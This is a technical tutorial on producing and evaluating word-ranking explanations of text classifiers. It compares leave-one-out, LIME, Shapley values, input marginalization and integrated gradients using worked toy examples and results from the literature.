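# Word-ranking explanations of text classifiers: how to produce them and how to test their faithfulness and stability

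## What a ranked list of words claims about a classifier

A word-ranking explanation lists the words in a text in order of their importance to a text classifier's decision about that text. A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. Many classifiers are neural networks with far too many parameters for anyone to read, so a short list of words is often used instead. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) defines an explanation as an ordered list of the text fragments most relevant to a prediction. It calls fragments that support the predicted class "evidence" and fragments that count against it "counter-evidence".

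A ranked list of words is easier to read than to interpret, because a word can matter to a classifier in several ways, and each way can put the same words in a different order.

### From text to score

A neural network works on numbers, so a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Further layers combine the embeddings and return one number per class, called the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The network that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni studied is small. It represents each word by 200 numbers and has 150 filters, each of which scans the text for an informative run of two, three or four words. A pooling step keeps only the strongest match for each filter,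 and the last layers turn those 150 matches into logits.

An explanation accounts for a single number, the target score, which is usually the logit or probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. The class stays fixed when someone alters the text, even if the model now predicts another one. An explainer is a procedure that gives each word an attribution score, meaning its importance to the target score for this one text. Sorting the words by attribution score gives the word ranking, and the top-k words are the first k. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a widely used explainer, LIME. It makes many altered copies of the text, usually by dropping words at random, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original counting more in the fit.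 The weights in that sum are the attribution scores.

A classifier small enough to check by hand makes the rest easier to follow. The text is "The film is not bad and the acting is superb", and the positive-class score is

score = 2S − 2B − N + 4NB

where S, B and N are 1 if "superb", "bad" and "not" are present and 0 otherwise. All other words count for nothing. The full text scores 2 − 2 − 1 + 4 = 3. If the negative class always has a logit of 0, softmax turns this into a probability of 0.95 for the positive class, and any score above 0 means a positive verdict.

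The first three terms score each word separately: "superb" adds 2, "bad" subtracts 2 and "not" subtracts 1. The term 4NB represents negation and applies only when "not" and "bad" are both present. Without it, the phrase "not bad" would lower the review's score by 3; with it, the phrase raises the score by 1. The formula ignores word order, so it would also score "bad, not superb" as praise, which a real network might not do. Ribeiro and colleagues report a real case of the same pattern, in which they used LIME to explain why an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word, classified "This is not bad." as positive. Both "not" and "bad" received positive weight, since only the two together produced that classification.

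Most explainers compare the text with a version that lacks a word. A removal rule is how the word is taken out, which can be by deleting it, masking it, zeroing its embedding or substituting another word. A baseline is the reference input that stands for "no information", such as a text whose embeddings are all zero. An unfamiliar input, which the literature calls out-of-distribution, is one unlike the training texts. "The film is not and the acting is superb" is probably one. The toy formula has a definite value for every combination of words, so unfamiliar inputs are not a problem for it. Its natural baseline is the text without any of the three words, which scores 0.

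The baseline can completely change how an explanation divides credit between inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), a standard method called integrated gradients gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the second input all the credit. Both results are valid because they compare the same inputs with different baselines.

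### Faithful, plausible and stable

A list can be good or bad in more than one respect. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the usual reference, distinguishes two of them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did with the input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. For the film review, the list "superb, acting, film" looks sensible, but two of its three words have no effect on the score. A list headed by "not" looks odd for a favourable review, but the numbers below show that it is the right list on one reading.

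Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its decision. So better user performance is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Users' approval is not evidence either, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement altogether. The stakes are highest where the explanation carries authority. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing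 but false account of what the prediction is based on.

They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation is an approximation, so a determined critic will always find a counter-example. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explainer is, and for which models and inputs.

Stability is how little the ranking changes when something that should not matter is varied, such as the random seed or harmless details of the text. Jacovi and Goldberg do not define the term, but they find a closely related assumption behind existing tests, which is that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning was similar, so the explanations should be similar too. On that assumption, an unstable explainer is unfaithful. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME as still popular despite documented instability across repeated runs. The assumption may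 fail when a network is retrained from a new seed, because the new network may reach the same decision through different reasoning, and a faithful list should then change.

A stable list is not necessarily faithful, so stability is worth having only when there is already some reason to think the list is faithful. Consider an explainer that puts the words of every text in alphabetical order. For the film review, its list begins "acting, and, bad". No new seed or retraining will alter that list, but it carries no information about the classifier, because the explainer never uses the classifier. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point more generally: if the only aim is to minimise how much an explanation changes under small changes to the input, the best explanation is a constant one, which the paper calls vacuous.

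### Four claims in one list

Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so testing it requires a definite claim. Jacovi and Goldberg treat highlighted words as claims about which parts of the input were more relevant to the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that this is still not definite, because such explanations "do not fix their own claim". A reader can take a ranked list in at least four ways: as the words the score responds to locally, the words without which it would fall, the words that share the credit for it, or the words that are enough to produce it. The four readings give these numbers for the film review.

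| Claim | "superb" | "not" | "bad" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local response: slope of the score | 2 | 3 | 2 | "not" |
| Fall in the score without the word | 2 | 3 | 2 | "not" |
| Share of the credit | 2 | 1 | 0 | "superb" |
| Score with this word alone | 2 | −1 | −2 | "superb" |

The local response is the slope of the score as a word is turned down very slightly. In a network, one would make a small change to the word's embedding. With "bad" present, the slope for N is −1 + 4 = 3. The second row shows the effect of deleting the whole word. Without "not" the review scores 0, a fall of 3. The two rows agree only because the formula is linear in each word taken separately, which is seldom true of networks. Even with this formula, they differ if the target score is the probability instead of the logit. At 0.95 the probability curve has flattened, so the slope for "superb" is only about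 0.09, but deleting "superb" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.73, a fall of 0.22.

The falls in the second row add up to 7, although the whole review scores only 3, because the negation term is counted twice. Removing either "not" or "bad" removes the term's 4 points, so each word's fall includes all 4. The third claim splits these points equally, which leaves "not" with −1 + 2 = 1 and "bad" with −2 + 2 = 0. With the 2 points for "superb", the shares add up to 3. This way of dividing a joint effect is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It gives "bad" the same share as "film" and "the", which have no effect on the score.

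On the fourth reading, "bad" ranks below them, because a review with "bad" as its only scoring word gets −2. But "not" and "bad" together score 1, which is enough for a positive verdict. Often a set of words is sufficient, and a ranking of single words can't show this. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) works with subsets of the input for this reason. A stricter version of the claim requires the verdict to stay the same whatever happens to the remaining words. "Superb" narrowly fails this test, because removing "not" and keeping "bad" gives a score of 0, a tie. The pair "not" and "bad" passes, and so does the pair "superb" and "not", so there can be more than one sufficient set.

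Working explainers differ in these ways. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) applies two of them to a rule similar to the film classifier. The rule returns "positive" if a review contains "good" or contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave "not" and "bad" equal positive weights and "good" a higher one. Anchors, which looks for the shortest set of words that almost always preserves the prediction when other words are removed, returned only "good". The difference doesn't mean that either explainer is faulty, because "good" is enough for a positive prediction and the other two words also affect how the rule behaves on nearby texts.

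Yeh and colleagues state the first three claims mathematically. They score an explanation by its infidelity, which is the average squared error when its attribution scores are used to predict how altering the input changes the model's output. The explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on the alterations chosen. For a vanishingly small change to one input, it is the gradient, or slope. For removing one whole input at a time, it is the fall in output that each removal causes. For removing random groups of inputs, with a particular weighting by group size, it is the Shapley value. So it makes little sense to ask which of the three is the true importance of a word. The same caution applies to the standard deletion measures, since removing the top words tests the second claim and keeping only the top words tests the fourth.

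### Who reads these lists, and for what

Developers read them to find spurious cues, words that occur with a class in the training data but should not determine it. In a well-known case, a random forest sorted newsgroup messages into "Christian" and "atheism" with 92.4% accuracy on test data. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) reports that LIME traced much of one "atheism" prediction to the word "Posting", without which the probability would fall from 0.58 to 0.43. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. In *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020), a neural classifier labeled a negative sentence positive, and the relevance scores pointed to "any" and "than". The paper suggests adding negative training examples that contain those words. The second claim suits this kind of work because the developer wants to know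 what would change if the model stopped using the word.

Auditors checking whether a classifier treats groups of people fairly need to keep the second claim apart from the fourth. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "I hate women". In a good hate-speech detector, the word "women" should be necessary for the verdict, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not sufficient, because merely mentioning women is harmless. A single importance score does not separate these two properties, and getting each one wrong causes a different error. If the name of a group is enough to trigger the detector, it will flag neutral remarks about that group. If the name is not needed, the verdict does not depend on the target of the abuse, and the detector may flag harmless sentences such as "I hate oranges".

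Some people are also owed a reason for a model's decision. The best-developed example is American consumer credit, where a lender that turns down an application must state its principal reasons. These models mostly score financial records rather than text, but the same difficulty arises with text. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to a risk score, but only in combination. Past delinquency adds 3 points by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points to each factor in the combination, so a notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the combination would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason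 to check it based on the notice.

Ranking factors by the fall in the score would correct this notice but introduce errors in others. For example, if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, removing one leaves the penalty in place. Each factor then gets a score of zero, and the notice omits both.

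## Scoring words by removing them

The most direct way to measure a word's contribution to a classifier's decision is to remove the word and run the classifier again. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all do this, but they differ in how many words they remove at a time and how they combine the results, which can change the ranking. All three treat the classifier as a black box. They need its target score for each altered text but not access to its weights.

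### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time. If f(x) is the target score of the full text and x₋ᵢ is the text without its i-th word, the attribution score of that word is

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

Scoring a text of n words takes n + 1 model calls, one for the full text and one for each deletion. The only setting is the removal rule, and two runs with the same rule on the same model give the same list. The ten-word film review needs eleven calls, which give the falls listed earlier: 3 for "not", 2 each for "superb" and "bad", and 0 for the other words.

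Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, were early to apply word removal to neural text classifiers. They measured how much removing a word changed the log-likelihood of the correct label (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it), then divided that change by the original log-likelihood. Dividing doesn't affect how words rank within a text, but it makes scores hard to compare between texts. When the model is confident in the correct label, the log-likelihood is close to zero, so even a small change is proportionally large.

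Some of Li and colleagues' scores were negative. In the very favourable sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", "bonehead" scored −0.82 because the network gave the correct label more probability without it. Li and colleagues used such words to find where the network went wrong, for instance on irony and on praise inside a concession. This works because they scored the correct label. When the score is for the predicted class instead, a negative value only marks evidence against the prediction, which may be legitimate.

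Redundancy is a serious blind spot for leave-one-out, as with the credit penalty that either of two factors could trigger. Take a second toy classifier,

score = min(W1 + W2, 1)

where W1 and W2 are 1 if the praising words "superb" and "brilliant" are present. With both present the score is 1. Deleting either one leaves it at 1, so both get an attribution score of 0, although the classifier uses nothing else. Deleting the two together would expose them, but a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words and a 300-word passage has 44,850, and there may be three praising words instead of two.

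### LIME

LIME avoids this problem by removing many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it, and Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what its standard implementation does with a text:

1. List the d distinct words of the text. Draw a number s at random from 1 to d, pick s of the words at random, and delete every occurrence of them.
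2. Repeat this until there are 5,000 altered copies, and run the classifier on each.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default.
4. Find the constant and the coefficients, one per word, whose sum over the words present best predicts the classifier's output on the copies. "Best" means the smallest weighted squared error, with a mild penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the attribution scores.

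Before the final fit, Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K words to keep by running a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. They report that running 5,000 samples through a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. A large neural network would take longer, since almost all the time is spent on the 5,000 calls to the classifier.

The film review has eight distinct words, ignoring capitalization. A copy that lacks one of them gets a weight of 0.97, one that lacks four gets 0.50, and one that lacks seven gets 0.04. The average copy has lost more than half its words. LIME also scores distinct words rather than positions. If a review contains "superb" twice and the classifier only checks whether the word occurs, leave-one-out deletes one occurrence at a time and scores both at 0, whereas LIME deletes both together, so its score reflects the word's effect.

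The fit is easiest to see without weights or random draws. The three scoring words of the film review can be present or absent in eight combinations, and the weighted sum that best fits all eight is

−1 + 2S + 1N + 0B

"Bad" gets 0 because adding it lowers the score by 2 when "not" is absent and raises it by 2 when "not" is present. No weighted sum of single words can reproduce the negation term, and this one is wrong by exactly 1 point on every combination, giving the full review 2 instead of 3. A user who sees only the coefficients would not know about this error, so it helps to ask for the error of the fit too. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it can be shown to the user with the explanation.

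### Shapley values

A Shapley value is a word's average effect over all the orders in which someone could add the words to an empty text. Written over subsets instead of orders, the value for word i in a text of n words is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other words and |S| is the number of words in it. In the film review, "superb" adds 2 whenever it arrives. "Not" adds −1 if it arrives before "bad" and 3 if it arrives after, which averages to 1. "Bad" adds −2 if it comes before "not" and 2 if it comes after, which averages to 0. The values sum to 3, the score of the review minus the score of the empty text, as completeness requires.

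The unweighted fit gave these same numbers, but only because the formula has no term with more than two words. If a classifier scores 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, each of those words has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a coefficient of 1/4 in the unweighted fit.

The Shapley and leave-one-out lists are both correct, because Shapley values divide the review's 3 points among its words and leave-one-out scores give the effect of deleting each word. In the redundancy example, deleting either praising word alone changes nothing, but together the two words add 1 point. Whichever word comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, averaged over the two orders.

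Exact Shapley values need the score of every subset, which means 1,024 calls for ten words and about a million for twenty. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) explained single predictions with Shapley values and used sampling to avoid scoring every subset. A simple scheme draws a random order, adds the words one by one, records each change in the score, and averages over many orders. Each order takes about n calls. The contribution of "not" is either −1 or 3, so its average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.2, which is small enough to keep "not" below "superb". Because the changes within each order add up to the full difference, the estimates satisfy completeness for any number of orders, but they still vary from run to run, as LIME's do.

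Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its usual name, SHAP. They proved that within a broad class of additive explanations, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. Their sampling version, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, and differs from LIME mostly in the weights. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to subsets that keep nearly all or almost none of the words, while LIME nearly ignores those that keep almost none. Sarpong and Commey list KernelSHAP among the methods that compute the same quantity as exact Shapley values.

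A partition approximation reduces the number of calls by keeping neighbouring words together. It splits the text into two halves, each half into two parts, and so on down to single words, forming a tree. It divides the credit between the halves by averaging over both orders, then divides each half's share among its parts in the same way. With a balanced tree, the number of calls grows roughly with the square of the text's length. If the first cut in the film review falls after "bad", the left half gets 1 and the right half 2, and the final scores are again 2, 1 and 0.

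The scores can depend on where the text is cut. In the earlier example of a classifier that needs three words together, if two of the words fall in the same half, they get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2, even though the classifier depends equally on all three. Scores of this kind are called Owen values, and they are a reasonable choice when the cuts follow the phrases of the text.

### What LIME's coefficients are on simple classifiers

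LIME fits a weighted regression to 5,000 random copies of the text, so it is not obvious that it finds the right words even when the right words are known. Mardaoui and Garreau check this mathematically for the standard text implementation, leaving out only the step that selects K words. They prove that as the number of copies grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values that depend on the classifier, the text and the settings, and they derive a formula for those values.

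As a result, the coefficients for the sum of two classifiers are the sums of their coefficients. The explanation of a random forest is therefore the combined explanation of its trees, apart from sampling noise. For a classifier that returns 1 if a given word is present and 0 otherwise, that word gets a coefficient of exactly 1 and all others get 0. For a classifier that returns 1 only if several words are all present, those words get large positive coefficients, and the rest get coefficients that shrink towards zero as the text gets longer, at least when the bandwidth is large. Mardaoui and Garreau combined such results to predict the coefficients for a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything". All three words stood out, "food" the most, and 100 runs of LIME on a Yelp review agreed with the prediction.

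They also analyze linear classifiers in which each word's input is its TF-IDF value, which is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. A word's coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of its classifier weight and its TF-IDF value. The factor exceeds 1 because the implementation rescales each text's TF-IDF vector to a fixed length, so deleting some words increases the values of those that remain. The factor is roughly the same for every word, so it doesn't change the ranking.

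These results are reassuring but limited. The number of copies that the proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and at the default bandwidth it contains a factor of e¹⁶⁰. The experiments suggest that 5,000 copies are enough for reviews of about 30 distinct words, but there is no theoretical guarantee with so few copies. The results also do not cover neural networks.

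The bandwidth is the other weak point. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and in one of their examples the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The scores for the film review are just as sensitive to the bandwidth. The LIME rows below were calculated by applying Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas to the review's eight distinct words, assuming unlimited copies. The last column gives the score of each praising word in the redundancy example, for a text of the same length.

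| Method | "superb" | "not" | "bad" | Each redundant word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| LIME, bandwidth 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LIME, bandwidth 0.25 (default) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 1.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.52 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

LIME comes close to leave-one-out when the bandwidth is narrow, because only copies with few deletions count, and close to the Shapley values when it is wide. The top word changes from "not" to "superb" at a bandwidth somewhere between 0.1 and 0.25. A LIME ranking is therefore incomplete without its bandwidth, which partly determines what the ranking measures.

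### What goes in the gap

After a word is removed, the network still needs some text as input, and the removal rule determines what that text is. According to Sarpong and Commey, the definition of "absent" is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. The rule can replace an absent word with a fixed reference, with values drawn without regard to the rest of the text, or with values that are likely given the rest. The last two options are equivalent only when the inputs are independent of each other, which the words in a sentence are not.

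Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, show what a fixed reference can do. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Putting a padding token in place of the second comma lowered that to 0.890, so the comma appears to matter. Kim and colleagues blame the unfamiliar input, and propose to average over plausible substitutes instead. Their method, input marginalization, uses BERT, a masked language model, meaning a network trained to guess hidden words from their context. It hides word i, collects BERT's probability for each possible substitute w, runs the classifier with each substitute in place, and averages:

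p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · p(y | x with w in place of word i)

The attribution score is the fall in the log-odds of class y from the original text to this average. Using BERT's full vocabulary, scoring one word would take 30,522 classifier calls, one per token. Skipping substitutes with a probability below 0.00001 reduces this to 791 calls on average, with almost identical scores. A cut-off of 0.001 reduces it to 33, with a correlation of 0.993.

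Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalization ranked words better than padding or an "unknown word" token did. They replaced the top-ranked words in 700 movie-review sentences, up to a fifth of each sentence, and tracked the classifier's confidence. The area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for padding.

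*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reproduced this result and showed that it depends on how the test removes words. The test used BERT to replace them, as input marginalization does, and input marginalization scored 0.492 against 0.507 for leave-one-out by deletion (lower is better). When the test deleted the top words instead, leave-one-out by deletion did best on the same task, at 0.424 against 0.473 for input marginalization.

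Pham and colleagues also used four other measures, making six in all, on three datasets of movie reviews, sentence pairs to compare, and questions about long passages, though not every measure covered every dataset. For one measure, they removed each method's top words from the movie-review data and retrained the classifier, reasoning that removing the words chosen by a better ranking should lower accuracy more. When they removed a tenth of the words, accuracy fell to 74.6% with leave-one-out and 76.2% with input marginalization. Larger removals, and a variant that used BERT to replace the words, showed no significant difference between the methods. Leave-one-out also overlapped more with words that people had highlighted, though that is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. When they randomised the classifier's last layer, which ought to change an explanation, the scores from input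 marginalization changed less than those from leave-one-out. They conclude that there is no evidence that input marginalization is better than leave-one-out.

However, they averaged over only BERT's ten most likely words instead of several hundred. The resulting scores had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the original method's on movie reviews, but the two versions did about equally well on the deletion test.

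They give two reasons for the result. First, deleting one word does little harm. It lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 3.5, 4.9 and 1.1 points on the three datasets, so realistic substitutes had little harm to prevent. Second, the method is flawed because BERT's most likely substitute is often the word it is replacing. This happens 49% of the time on movie reviews and 65% on the long passages, and in those cases BERT gives the word an average probability of more than 0.8. The average over substitutes then consists mostly of the original text, so its difference from the original is close to zero. In a review containing "stepping stone", BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the word scored near zero, and it still did after three randomisations of the classifier.

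In the film review, suppose that a masked language model gives "superb" a probability of 0.9 in its place and divides the rest among neutral words. Averaging the toy score over those substitutes gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so "superb" gets 0.2 instead of 2, even though the classifier is the same. The scores also depend on the language model. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on movie reviews, the score of "movie" in one example fell from 0.631 to 0.321.

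Input marginalization in effect compares a word with its likely alternatives, which is sometimes what a reader wants. In a review that used "bit" to soften "disappointing", Kim and colleagues' method gave "bit" a negative score for the negative class because the likely alternatives included stronger words such as "very". But the method is a poor guide to whether the classifier uses a word that is easy to guess from context.

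The case for realistic substitutes is stronger when many words are removed at once. The same classifiers were 16 to 26 percentage points less accurate on LIME's copies, which have many words missing. Pham and colleagues had BERT fill each gap in those copies with one substitute, and the new rankings did better in every retraining test, where a larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking. Deleting 30% of the words lowered accuracy to 70.8% with the new rankings and to 77.5% with ordinary LIME. Agreement with human highlights did not improve. Sampled Shapley values also use texts with many gaps, so they probably have the same problem, though Pham and colleagues did not test them.

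Other removal rules do not use a neural language model. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, replace a word with a random one of the same part of speech. If the word carries sentiment, the replacement has the opposite sentiment, so "great" may become "awful". This makes sentiment words stand out, but it also builds into the scores the expectation that sentiment matters, which is a problem when the goal is to find out whether the classifier relies on something else. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, object that using a neural generator means explaining one black box with another. They instead start from real texts of the opposite class and insert words from the explained text where short word sequences in a corpus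 suggest that they fit.

### Choosing by length, budget and access

The methods differ sharply in how many classifier calls they need. The sampled Shapley values below use 100 orders, and input marginalization uses the average of 791 substitutes per word.

| Method | 20 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 21 | 301 |
| LIME, default | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Shapley values, sampled | about 2,000 | about 30,000 |
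| Shapley values, exact | about 1 million | impossible |
| Input marginalization | about 16,000 | about 237,000 |

Sampling is unnecessary for very short texts. Cai and colleagues point out that randomly dropping words cannot produce enough distinct copies when a text has only a few words. The film review has only 256 subsets, so most of LIME's 5,000 copies would be repeats. For texts of up to about twelve distinct words, running every subset once takes fewer classifier calls than a default LIME run. Those outputs are enough to compute leave-one-out scores, exact Shapley values and any linear fit, all without sampling noise.

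For a sentence or a short paragraph, leave-one-out is the sensible first step because it needs few classifier calls, is repeatable and is easy to explain. If nearly all the scores are close to zero while the classifier is confident, redundancy is a likely cause, and LIME or sampled Shapley values are worth the extra calls. Shapley values are useful when the scores need to add up to the total change in the classifier's output from removing all the words. LIME needs fewer calls on longer texts, but someone has to choose and report a bandwidth.

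Long documents are hard for all of these methods. Deleting a single word barely changes the score, and if LIME uses 5,000 copies of a document with 300 distinct words, it has about 17 copies per coefficient. Scoring sentences or phrases first, and then the words inside the highest-scoring ones, reduces both problems.

Access matters less, except when a service returns only a class label, without a probability. Leave-one-out then reveals almost nothing about the words, because deleting "superb" or "bad" from the film review leaves the verdict positive, and deleting "not" produces a tie. LIME and sampled Shapley values can still use the labels, coded as 0 and 1, because they average over many copies of the review, and the verdict varies across those copies.

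## Scoring words from gradients and attention

Anyone with access to a classifier's weights can score every word without removing any. The software used to train neural networks computes gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in a number inside the network. It can also compute gradients for the numbers that represent the words. One forward pass gives the target score and one backward pass gives all the gradients, however long the text is, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate forward pass for every word.

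### From a slope to an integral

The gradient of the target score with respect to a word's embedding is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. For a simpler example with one number per word, let S, N and B in the film formula take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1. At the full review, the slopes are 2 for "superb", 3 for "not" and 2 for "bad".

A slope gives the effect of a small change, not of the whole word. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the size of the input:

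aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input estimates how far the score would fall if the input went to zero and the slope stayed the same. In the film review each input is 1, so the scores are 3 for "not", 2 for "superb" and 2 for "bad". These match the leave-one-out scores because the formula is linear in each word taken separately. They therefore also add up to 7 instead of 3. Sarpong and Commey note that gradient times input satisfies completeness only when the model is linear.

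The slope can also be zero for a word that matters, which is usually called saturation. In the redundancy example, the score is W1 + W2 capped at 1, and the two praising words bring the sum to 2. Turning either one down slightly leaves the sum above the cap, so both words get 0, as they did with leave-one-out.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with saturation by measuring the slope at many points instead of one. The points lie on a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, and α is the fraction of the way along:

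IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

An input's score is its distance from its baseline value times its average slope along the line. For the film review with a baseline of zero, all three indicators equal α at each point on the line. The slope for "superb" is always 2. The slope for "not" is −1 + 4α, which rises from −1 to 3 and averages 1. The slope for "bad" is −2 + 4α, which rises from −2 to 2 and averages 0. So the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. Each redundant praising word gets 0.5, because its slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second.

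These scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to f(x) − f(x′). At every step along the line, the change in the target score is the sum of the changes that the separate inputs cause, and adding up all the steps gives the total change.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum, typically of 20 to 300 steps according to Sarpong and Commey. Checking completeness then shows, with little extra computation, whether there are enough steps. The table shows the film review with the slope measured at the end of each step.

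| Steps | "superb" | "not" | "bad" | Total (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 3.20 |
| 300 | 2 | 1.007 | 0.007 | 3.013 |

With one step, the method is gradient times input. A wrong total means that the sum is too coarse, but individual scores can be inaccurate even when the total is correct, because errors in different words can cancel.

Integrated gradients matches Shapley values here because the toy formula is a sum of products of different words. In a product of k words, each word has a slope of αᵏ⁻¹ along the line, which averages to 1/k, and Shapley values also split a product equally. A deep network may not respond to half-strength words in this way. Suppose the negation term were 4N²B instead of 4NB. Since N² equals N when N is 0 or 1, the classifier would give every version of the review the same score as before, and leave-one-out,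 LIME and Shapley values would not change. But gradient times input would now give "not" a score of 7, and integrated gradients would give 1.67 to "not" and −0.67 to "bad", because both methods also depend on how the classifier responds to inputs that correspond to no text.

### From a vector to one number

A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, so the gradient for each word is a vector, which we have to reduce to a single attribution score. One way is to take the vector's norm, or length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Another is to take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adding up the products. This is the natural extension of gradient times input. The following example uses three words with two-dimensional embeddings and a classifier whose score is linear in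 the embeddings.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Norm of gradient | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plot" | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | 4.24 | 0 |
| "fresh" | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3 |
| "slow" | (1, 2) | (−2, 0) | 2 | −2 |

The norm ranks the words "plot", "slow", "fresh", while the dot product ranks them "fresh", "plot", "slow". Some implementations take the norm after multiplying, which gives a third order: "plot", "fresh", "slow".

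The norm is the fastest rate at which moving the embedding could change the score. "Plot" ranks high because some small moves would change the score a lot, even though shrinking the embedding towards zero would not change it. Because a norm is never negative, it also doesn't show that "slow" counts against the predicted class. The dot product keeps the sign, and for integrated gradients only the plain sum preserves completeness. The sum is therefore the better default for a list meant to show evidence for a class. Researchers can also test the choice between norm and sum on classifiers in which they have planted a cue of known importance.

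When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the pieces' scores also have to be combined into one. Signed scores can be added without changing the total for the text. Norms have no such rule, and adding them favours words with many pieces. In *QUACKIE*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) needed one score per sentence and tested both the sum and the maximum of the token scores, because they saw arguments for each.

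### Baselines and paths for text

Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and for text the *Axiomatic Attribution* paper suggests an all-zero embedding. It also notes that most networks have a baseline where the prediction is near zero, so that the scores account for nearly all of the output. But no word has an all-zero embedding, and the classifier's output for it may be far from neutral.

Two alternatives, the padding token and the mask token, are real tokens. Padding tokens fill up short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Transformers such as BERT normally ignore those positions, so the network may learn little about what a padding embedding means. The mask token has the advantage that BERT's original training used it. But a text made entirely of masks is unlike anything in that training, and fine-tuning for classification usually involves no masks.

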